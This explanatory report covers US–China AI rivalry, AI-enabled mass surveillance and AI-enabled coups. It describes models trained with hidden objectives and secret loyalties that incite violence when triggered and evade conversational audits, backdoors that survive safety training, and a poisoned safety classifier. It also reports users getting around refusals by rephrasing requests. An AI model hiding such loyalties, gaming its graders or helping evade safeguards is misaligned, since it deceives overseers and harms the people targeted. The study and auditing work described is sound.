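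At the start, US intelligence learns that China has an advanced AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. American spies then start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks, because China is fixing flaws faster than ever before. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points towards Beijing, but the attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

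Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. They wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested trying to acquire the model itself. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which is how a commitment problem would look to decision-makers.

The players also complained that they knew too little about LING MAO and about how far similar American models had progressed, so secrecy at home was a problem too. They asked for advance plans to protect infrastructure and work with allies.

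China's first visible move in this scenario was to repair its own software. Any country with a good model might take this defensive step, but it threatened the United States by ending its ability to spy. The cyberattacks came soon afterwards, so the exercise can't show whether the repairs alone would have led players to recommend sabotage. It also can't show how often real leaders would escalate, because there were only a few sessions and players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

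Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of another scenario, "Two Moonshots", in which players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. All the players had the same reports about the Chinese programme, which suggests that the difference came largely from their beliefs about what AGI would do. In terms of the example above, the first group had a lower P.

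RAND has since built a game called Breakwater to study when AI rivals would attack each other's programmes. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents observations from early plays as hypotheses, and none of these games can support much more than that.

### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. In the example, convincing a rival of this would raise P, the value the rival expects from waiting if the programme is real. Increasing P from 0.2 to 0.25 raises the threshold for war from 67 to 80 per cent. At 0.3, waiting is at least as good for the rival as fighting, whatever it believes about the programme.

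Promises alone will do little to reassure rivals, because an aggressive state would make the same promises. Governments often make a promise more believable by staking something on it, such as their reputation. But Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care what others think of it. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders take office or because the current ones are tempted by dominance once they can achieve it.

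Giving up something valuable up front doesn't solve the problem either. An aggressive state would gladly do so to avoid a war before its AI was ready, since it has even more to gain from the delay than a peaceful one. Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state give up something it can recover by behaving well. For example, the United States could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. But the assets would have to be worth more than world domination, and nobody has set up anything like this before.

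A stronger option is to make domination impossible, perhaps by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals cheaply. Even an AI that did refuse might help invent other technologies that could be used for conquest, or help build a successor without the same limits.

These objections are most serious if the rival is certain that the United States will get, and wants to use, a decisive advantage. Real rivals are probably unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to it, and how long it would last. Patell and Guest therefore think that several weak measures together might be enough to keep a rival from attacking. They suggest holding regular diplomatic talks, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should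 behave, and setting rules on who in government may use the most capable systems.

### Verification without exposing secrets

Rivals would trust restraint more if they could verify it. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to know that the models it has heard of can't be used against it and that no other capable models exist. The second is much harder to show.

Arms control offers a partial model. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Several proposals for AI are similarly designed to establish one fact and conceal everything else.

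| Method | What inspectors would learn | What could stay secret | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | How much computing power each site has | Models, data and uses | Hidden sites |
| Limiting the connections between groups of chips | Whether the site could train a very large model | Models, data and uses | New training methods that need less communication |
| Re-running random samples of work on sealed equipment | Whether the work matches what the state declared | Models and data, if the equipment is secure | Both sides would have to trust the equipment |
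| Testing models directly | What the models can do | Very little | Armed forces would probably refuse |
| Interviewing staff | Whatever the staff know and will say | Depends on the questions | Staff could reveal military secrets or lie |

Counting chips could begin soonest, because it needs little new technology and reveals nothing about what a model does. It would still disclose the location and size of military sites, though satellites can already find most large ones. Limits on connections would reveal almost as little, because an inspector could check the cables and switches without reading any of the data. A site could still run military models that it couldn't train.

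Re-running a sample of a state's computations could reveal more about forbidden work while giving away less about permitted work. The state would record its computations in a form it couldn't later alter. Sealed equipment would then repeat a random sample of them and report only whether the results matched the record. If 1 per cent of the recorded computations were forbidden, checking 300 at random would catch at least one forbidden computation about 95 per cent of the time. But the equipment must not leak secrets to the inspectors or let the state fake the results. In a 2025 RAND study of verification, Baker and colleagues found that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

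Some researchers also want to build limits into the chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, might take "several years" to develop.

Each of these methods works only on chips that inspectors know about. A state that declared 90 per cent of its chips and passed every inspection could still train a secret model on the rest. Inspections would therefore have to be combined with tracing chips from the factory. The most realistic agreement on military AI would probably limit the computing power of secret programmes without examining what they use it for. This would make a large hidden lead less likely, but it would not reassure a rival that fears the other side has a better algorithm.

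### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any system of inspections. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which set the next exchange for November. The American text refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

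US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the two countries expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to hold their third meeting of the year.

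After that meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover much more, but outsiders have only Bessent's account of it and no definition of "involved", which could cover an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from a computer's list.

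A direct channel could help in a crisis like the one in Cyber Surprise. Beijing could tell Washington that an AI had escaped its control, or that someone else was responsible for the attacks. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a guilty government would say the same. The channel also would not show whether a secret programme exists. A treaty with inspections looks distant for now, because Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

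### Is China racing?

Much of the American case for haste assumes that China is racing to build superintelligence. The public evidence is mixed, partly because people mean different things by a race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but CSIS's *Red Kraken*, written after an exercise with members of Congress in July, says that China has just declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, say that the American and Chinese governments have both made leadership in AI a strategic aim and that their leading companies are racing to AGI.

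These statements are compatible if China wants to lead in AI generally but has not committed to a crash programme for superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. But DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and it would be odd for the government to allow this if it expected those models to decide the balance of power.

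None of this rules out a secret state programme, which might well leave the public record looking much as it does now. American analysts should still be wary of treating a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, because that reasoning would justify suspicion of any country. American leaders' public statements give Chinese analysts more to worry about, including the congressional commission's call for a race to AGI and Trump's declaration, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

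## How AI changes domestic surveillance

A government can also secretly use AI against its own population, and it doesn't need better AI than other states have. Models that companies already sell or give away are capable enough for much of this. Mass surveillance is the collection and analysis of data on a whole population rather than on named suspects. Governments have had the technology to collect data on that scale for decades, but they never had enough staff to read it.

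### From collection to action

A state watches a population in five steps. It collects calls, messages, location records, payments and camera footage, and links the records that belong to the same person. It then reads or listens to the content, ranks people by how much they interest it, and acts on the result, for example by questioning someone or stopping them at the border.

Computers took over most of the collecting long ago, because phones and websites produce records automatically and storage is cheap. Linking two records was also easy when they shared a phone number, but when they didn't, an investigator might need hours to work out that an anonymous blogger was a particular schoolteacher. Reading slowed agencies the most. Software could pick out every message containing the word "bomb", but a person had to judge whether the writer was planning an attack or reviewing a film. This delayed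 ranking as well, since an agency can't sensibly rank people whose files nobody has read.

Language models can read ordinary text in most major languages, usually tell a threat from a joke, and summarise the text in a form that other software can sort. The state then needs far fewer people to do the reading. It still needs police to make arrests, but a computer can block a bank account or a train ticket by itself.

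A system in Mali covers nearly all of these steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Lakana 360, which one consultant built for the state intelligence service with Claude's help. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards. It recognises a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and matches people to the national biometric register. It also flags anyone who uses encryption and infers secret meetings. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on its owner. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the dossier-writing component.

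AI can read only what a state can collect in readable form. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message, so the company that carries it can't hand over its contents. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the company may still have account details and connection records. A state can also get the messages by hacking the sender's or recipient's phone.

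### The price of reading everything

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. Even with that many people, it read only a small part of what East Germans wrote. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 people. At that ratio, a country of 330 million, roughly the size of the United States, would need 1.8 million full-time officers. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $180 billion a year.

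Language models process text in tokens, which are word fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that a model reads 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, for each of 330 million people:

330 million × 10,000 = 3.3 trillion tokens a day

At $0.10 per million tokens, reading these files with AI costs $330,000 a day, or about $120 million a year. At $2 per million, it costs $2.4 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the more than $100 billion the United States spent on intelligence in the 2024 financial year. A person reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each file, so the same job would take more than 20 million people working eight hours every day.

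Both prices are realistic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens for text the model read, and $0.05 for the smallest version, GPT-5 nano. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, released two months later, cost $1. The best models cost more, but an agency wouldn't need them for most of the reading. It could have a cheap model read everything for $120 million, then pass the most interesting 1 per cent to a model that charges $2 per million tokens, for another $24 million. A state that ran an open model on its own computers would pay for chips and electricity instead.

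The calculation leaves out the text the model writes, for which developers charge more than for the text it reads. A 200-token note on each person every day would add about $10 million a year at GPT-5 nano's launch price of $0.40 per million tokens, or $240 million at GPT-5's price of $10. Models that reason at length before answering might write ten times as much. The calculation also omits the costs of obtaining and storing the data, transcribing speech, rereading old files to make sense of new ones, and paying people to check the results. Video would cost far more to process than text. A real programme could cost several times the simple estimate, but even ten times that estimate's higher figure would be $24 billion, a fraction of the cost of employing officers at the Stasi's ratio.

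### Unmasking anonymous writers

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do the difficult part of linking records. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles gave their real identities. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, and declined to guess in most of the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

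They also built a cheaper method for searching large collections. A model summarises every account, and software finds the accounts with the most similar summaries. A second model picks the most likely match, and in most of the tests a stronger model checks that choice. The method discards matches that look too uncertain, and whoever runs it can adjust the cutoff to identify more people or make fewer mistakes. The table gives the share of people it identified with a cutoff strict enough that 99 per cent of its matches were correct. The older method compares lists of attributes, such as employers or film ratings, without using a language model to find the match.

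| What the method had to match | Accounts searched | Share identified | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |
| One Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

People who wrote more were much easier to identify. In the film test, when 90 per cent of its matches were correct, the method identified 3 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

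Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. A careful dissident would reveal less. The test closest to real anonymity used transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent apparently identified nine of 33 scientists and got two wrong, but nobody could fully confirm the matches. But a government has records that Lermen's team lacked, such as the internet address from which someone posted.

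Models can also infer facts that a writer never states. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who complains in a post about waiting to make a "hook turn", mentions a bra size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer that the writer is a woman of about 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. Chen and colleagues built an agent that assembles a profile from public sources, given little more than a name and an employer or university. They report that over 90 per cent of the facts it found were accurate, and that a profile took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3. At that price, profiling 330 million people once would cost up to $1 billion. But if one fact in ten is wrong, a file of 30 facts contains about three mistakes, and the officer reading it won't know which facts are wrong.

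*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared how well six models and people could guess 12 personal attributes from posts and pictures, and found that the models were more accurate and faster. The profiles were artificial and two other AI models judged the answers, so this is weaker evidence about real people than the tests on Hacker News.

### What governments already do

The best public evidence of state use comes from AI companies that found government users on their own systems. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, an intelligence unit in China that monitors religious groups replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The operator gave Claude, Anthropic's AI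 model, dossier templates with a space for anything officials could use as leverage over the person.

Other Chinese users worked on what the authorities call "stability maintenance", the suppression of protest and dissent. A municipal police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. In a related case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report until the user rephrased the request. It then named ten private citizens for the police to question, watch closely or stop from taking complaints to the authorities. A state security bureau used Claude to write an instruction manual so that the rest of its staff could work the same way. The bureau also asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, Canada.

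Anthropic found 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked with high confidence to Iran's domestic security forces. Both units fed a central system called Arman, in which a person's file lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and has a tab labelled "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but collected the identities of social media users.

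OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the reports suggested that the operators went ahead without it. The operation may have had so many staff despite using AI because impersonating officials and forging documents take more work than reading posts. OpenAI had already reported in October 2025 that people using accounts linked to Chinese government bodies had asked for help analysing large amounts of social media data, according to IT Brew (2025).

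The companies' reports can't show how common such surveillance is, because each company sees only what people type into its own products. Some of the evidence is also just what users claimed, and they may have exaggerated. Anthropic is fairly sure who the Iranians were, but it has low confidence that a Chinese state contractor ran the operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Bans have limited effect because some users switch to open models. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, but Lakana 360 still works because the language model that writes its dossiers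 runs on the state's own computers.

### What US law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that this protection does not cover records people give to a bank or phone company. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires police to get a warrant before demanding a week or more of location records from a phone company.

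*Carpenter* did not deal with records that the government buys. Data brokers collect location and browsing records from apps and websites and sell them to advertisers and other buyers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such location data and did not think *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. In 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups again asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole.

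Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies target foreigners abroad and collect their communications from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. Agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agency also gets the American's side of the conversation, and the FBI can later search for it without a warrant. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

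Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on an extension, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in effect until they expire. The court approved the last set in March 2026, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and evidence that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

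The government wants Section 702 back and says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). Some supporters of Section 702 hope to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that this would happen before a new Democratic majority takes office, and that the new majority would probably reform the law. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the extension in the bill.

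The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American's communications. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that requiring one for information the government already holds would be a mistake, given the danger from terrorism and espionage, while lawmakers from both parties say the Fourth Amendment calls for one (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). A warrant rule based on searches might not cover much of what AI can do. The law defines a search, or "query", as using search terms to retrieve Americans' communications. If a model read everything in the database and reported whatever looked suspicious, that might not count as a query, and the FBI's published query totals might not include it.

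Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA doesn't cover, most of it abroad. No court has to approve this collection, and it can pick up large numbers of Americans' messages. Rules approved by the attorney general limit how agencies may keep and use information about Americans, but many of the details are secret, and a president can change the order without Congress.

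### Whether lawful purchases amount to mass surveillance

In February 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that existing law does not prevent mass surveillance of Americans. The government can buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal very little, but powerful AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of every person's life. He said such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. This gap in the law was one reason Anthropic insisted on a contractual limit, and the dispute over that limit later went to court.

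The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, that it had no interest in doing it, and that it only wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its officials also objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

The two sides partly meant different things by "mass surveillance." If it means intercepting everyone's calls without legal authority, the Pentagon is right that the law forbids it. But Amodei was concerned about records the government can lawfully buy, and the Pentagon did not say in its reply whether it would use AI to combine such records on millions of Americans. Its objection to a company's veto is more persuasive, because elected lawmakers have a better claim to set such limits than a supplier does, although Congress has not set one on this use of AI.

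Courts might restrict the government's use of AI to combine purchased data. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court accepted that a long record of someone's movements can reveal much more than any single sighting, even when a phone company collected the record for ordinary business. A judge could apply the same reasoning to data combined by AI, but someone would first have to show that the government had used the AI on them, which is difficult if the programme is secret.

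No public evidence shows that the US government has used AI to surveil the population as a whole. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that Biddle obtained on the military's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts cover intelligence work, logistics and warfighting. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were helping to build systems for surveillance and targeting. But the military's surveillance may be entirely foreign, and many of the documents are heavily redacted.

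### False alarms

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 330 million are planning terrorist attacks. An AI system correctly flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

Plotters flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Innocent people flagged: 329,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 330,000

Only about one flagged person in 330 is a plotter. If an investigator needed one week to clear or confirm each person, checking the whole list would take more than 6,000 years of work, or a year of full-time work by about half the FBI's special agents. The system also misses ten plotters. The assumed accuracy of 99 per cent is generous, because there have been too few real plotters to train or test such a system properly.

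AI can reduce this problem. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 980 plotters and only about 330 innocent people. But the same odd purchase or angry message could mislead both checks. To get independent results, the agency would need new evidence, such as the contents of the suspect's phone, and searching an American's phone normally requires a warrant.

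Rare targets also make the identification experiments harder to interpret. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9 per cent of identifiable writers, with 90 per cent of its matches correct. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them, so to be correct 90 per cent of the time it could make only one false match. But the test included only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the method made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06 per cent, which would mean about 600 false matches for every nine correct ones.

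A government looking for its political opponents has a much easier task, because there are far more of them. With the same error rates, the share of correct flags rises steeply as the group gets larger:

| Whom the state is looking for | Number of people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist plotters | 1,000 | 990 | 330,000 | 0.3% |
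| Supporters of a banned movement | 1 million | 990,000 | 329,000 | 75% |
| Critics of the government | 50 million | 49.5 million | 280,000 | 99.4% |

Critics are also easier to recognise than terrorists, because they often say in public what they think, while terrorists try to look like everyone else. A repressive government may not mind many of the mistakes that would waste a counterterrorism officer's time, because questioning an innocent person can frighten that person's friends into keeping quiet.

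Governments often know their opponents' names already and need AI only to monitor them. The Chinese bureau that asked about the Vancouver march was following activists and organisations it had already identified. A state that searches for new targets can stop at a number its officers can handle. The Iranian unit's 39 accounts were few enough for one person to check by hand.

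## How a small group could use secret AI to take and keep power

Even with a list of its critics, a government needs police officers to arrest them, officials to sign the orders and perhaps soldiers to clear the streets, and any of these people can refuse. A coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, usually fails if too many of them refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, AI does so much of their work that the plotters can manage without them.

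### Why rulers need other people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's gas, water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days.

Soldiers can obstruct a leader by carrying out orders slowly or half-heartedly. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not do it. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

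A coup can succeed without most of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of the Oxford research institute Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts them, other units join them, which makes the claim true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way.

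The plotters also have to keep their plan secret until they act. If each of n people has an independent chance l of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is:

(1 − l)^n

If each member of a plot has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot of 100 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has a 77 per cent chance. AI that does the work of the other 95 would therefore help the plotters keep their secret, even if all 95 would have been willing to take part.

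Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like weapons design, hacking and political strategy, far beyond what existed when they wrote. They see three risk factors: leaders could openly have AI trained to obey them, someone could secretly train it to serve them, or a few people could keep its most powerful abilities to themselves.

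### AI that obeys the leader

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat replaces many of its soldiers with armed robots. The president, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. Some people object, but the army needs the robots quickly. The president later orders them to close parliament and tells them his lawyers have approved the order.

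The best time to prevent a robot army loyal to the president is when the armed forces decide whose orders the robots will follow and test how they respond to illegal orders. After delivery, opponents would have to change the software on machines the president already controls, and the law might not support them. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that such an army would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text, read line by line, forbids it.

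A president could also use AI to turn an intelligence agency against political opponents, without any robots. If a president today asks for a file on an opposition politician, the analysts may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. AI analysts trained to give the president's instructions priority would write it. The agency could prevent this by requiring several officials outside the president's office to approve any investigation of a domestic politician, as long as the software cannot run without their approval.

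### The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

Armed forces already have reasons to want AI that rarely refuses requests. Biddle found the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in Pentagon records, in an updated version of an OpenAI contract worth up to $200 million over two years. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version.

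OpenAI says the phrase came from an earlier draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon also denies that the final contract includes it. But Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the one signed, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders can't check whether the phrase is in it.

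The request has an ordinary military explanation. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes that OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan specific attacks or choose targets for strikes, which are routine tasks for military planners. A medic asking about nerve agents might also get a refusal meant for civilians. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* notes that the documents do not specify which requests the model should rarely refuse.

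A model could have a very low refusal rate and still refuse every illegal order. If 100 out of a million requests are illegal and the model refuses only those, its refusal rate is 0.01 per cent. But if it also refuses 1 per cent of the lawful requests by mistake, that adds about 10,000 refusals, and 99 per cent of all its refusals are wrong. Officers would understandably want the developer to fix this. The easiest fix is to make the model less willing to refuse any request, legal or not. If the contract measured only the overall refusal rate, this would look the same as a real improvement.

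American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders. According to Forethought, military AI has so far followed instructions, while its human operators have been responsible for making sure those instructions are legal. This works only while there are operators who can refuse. To replace them safely with AI, a developer would have to train it to refuse some orders even when a senior officer insisted they were lawful, and few armies are likely to ask for that.

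AI suppliers have given the Pentagon different amounts of control over their models. Albergotti (2026) reported in February, in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, that Google and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon put their models to "all lawful uses" and had removed some of the models' restrictions. OpenAI accepted the same term for the Pentagon's general AI platform but supplied the standard ChatGPT, which could still refuse some requests.

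OpenAI negotiated further conditions for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises that company engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be involved, and rules out domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that some critics fear the Pentagon could change the provision on autonomous weapons at will. Conditions that defer to the law also offer little protection against a president who already controls how officials interpret it.

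### Secret loyalties

Opponents can object to AI that is openly loyal. A secretly loyal model appears to serve the institution that uses it, but someone has deliberately trained it to advance another person's interests. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues that describes a range of such models, from those that do one specific thing in response to a specific trigger to those that judge for themselves when and how to help that person.

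According to the coup report, the head of an AI company is the person most likely to try this. In its scenario, the chief executive first replaces employees with AI that follows his instructions. He then tells it to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model does the same to its successor. Eventually the armed forces use the company's AI to design their drones and communication networks, which are secretly loyal to him too.

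An insider at an intelligence agency that adapts a commercial model would have less to do, because he would need to corrupt only the final round of training, which the agency runs where the developer can't see it.

Both plots are easiest to stop during training, before a compromised model has helped to build or test anything else. Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of the work and that several people review all the code. If the army checks only the finished drones, the AI that designed them may already have prepared them to pass those checks.

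### What experiments on hidden behaviour have found

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupted training documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Larger models did not need noticeably more, although they trained on far more data (summarised in Lamerton and Roger, 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). However, the planted behaviour, producing nonsense in response to a certain phrase, was far simpler than loyalty to a person.

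In an auditing experiment earlier that year, Anthropic had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the software that scored the model's answers. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded within three days. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

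Lamerton and Roger then tested loyalty to a person by training small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician. The model behaved like an ordinary assistant unless a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on. It then encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the trigger.

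They tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation alone, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance:

| What the auditor knew | How often the tests exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The kind of conversation that triggers this loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician it favours, but not the trigger | 0–17%, depending on the model and test |

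Even with full information, an automated auditing program triggered the behaviour in only 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main loyal models. It also got similar-looking answers from the smallest ordinary model 70 per cent of the time.

Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of the training conversations for anything worrying. It picked out corrupted examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when they made up a larger share.

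Simple arithmetic shows why conversation is such a poor test. If a fraction f of ordinary conversations would trigger the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random conversations, assuming it always appears when triggered, is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the trigger occurs in one conversation in 100,000, an auditor who reads 10,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. The person who planted the loyalty knows the trigger and can use it to activate the loyalty on the first try.

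Lamerton and Roger cite one experiment in which hidden behaviours survived safety training, and another in which a simple measurement of a model's internal activity detected such behaviours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also examines models' internals. It covers several model families and several ways of planting a behaviour, so that a quirk of one training method can't explain the results.

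A company might also monitor its models while they work, but someone who controls the training can corrupt the monitor too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2026 finding that 32 corrupted examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a classifier meant to block harmful requests.

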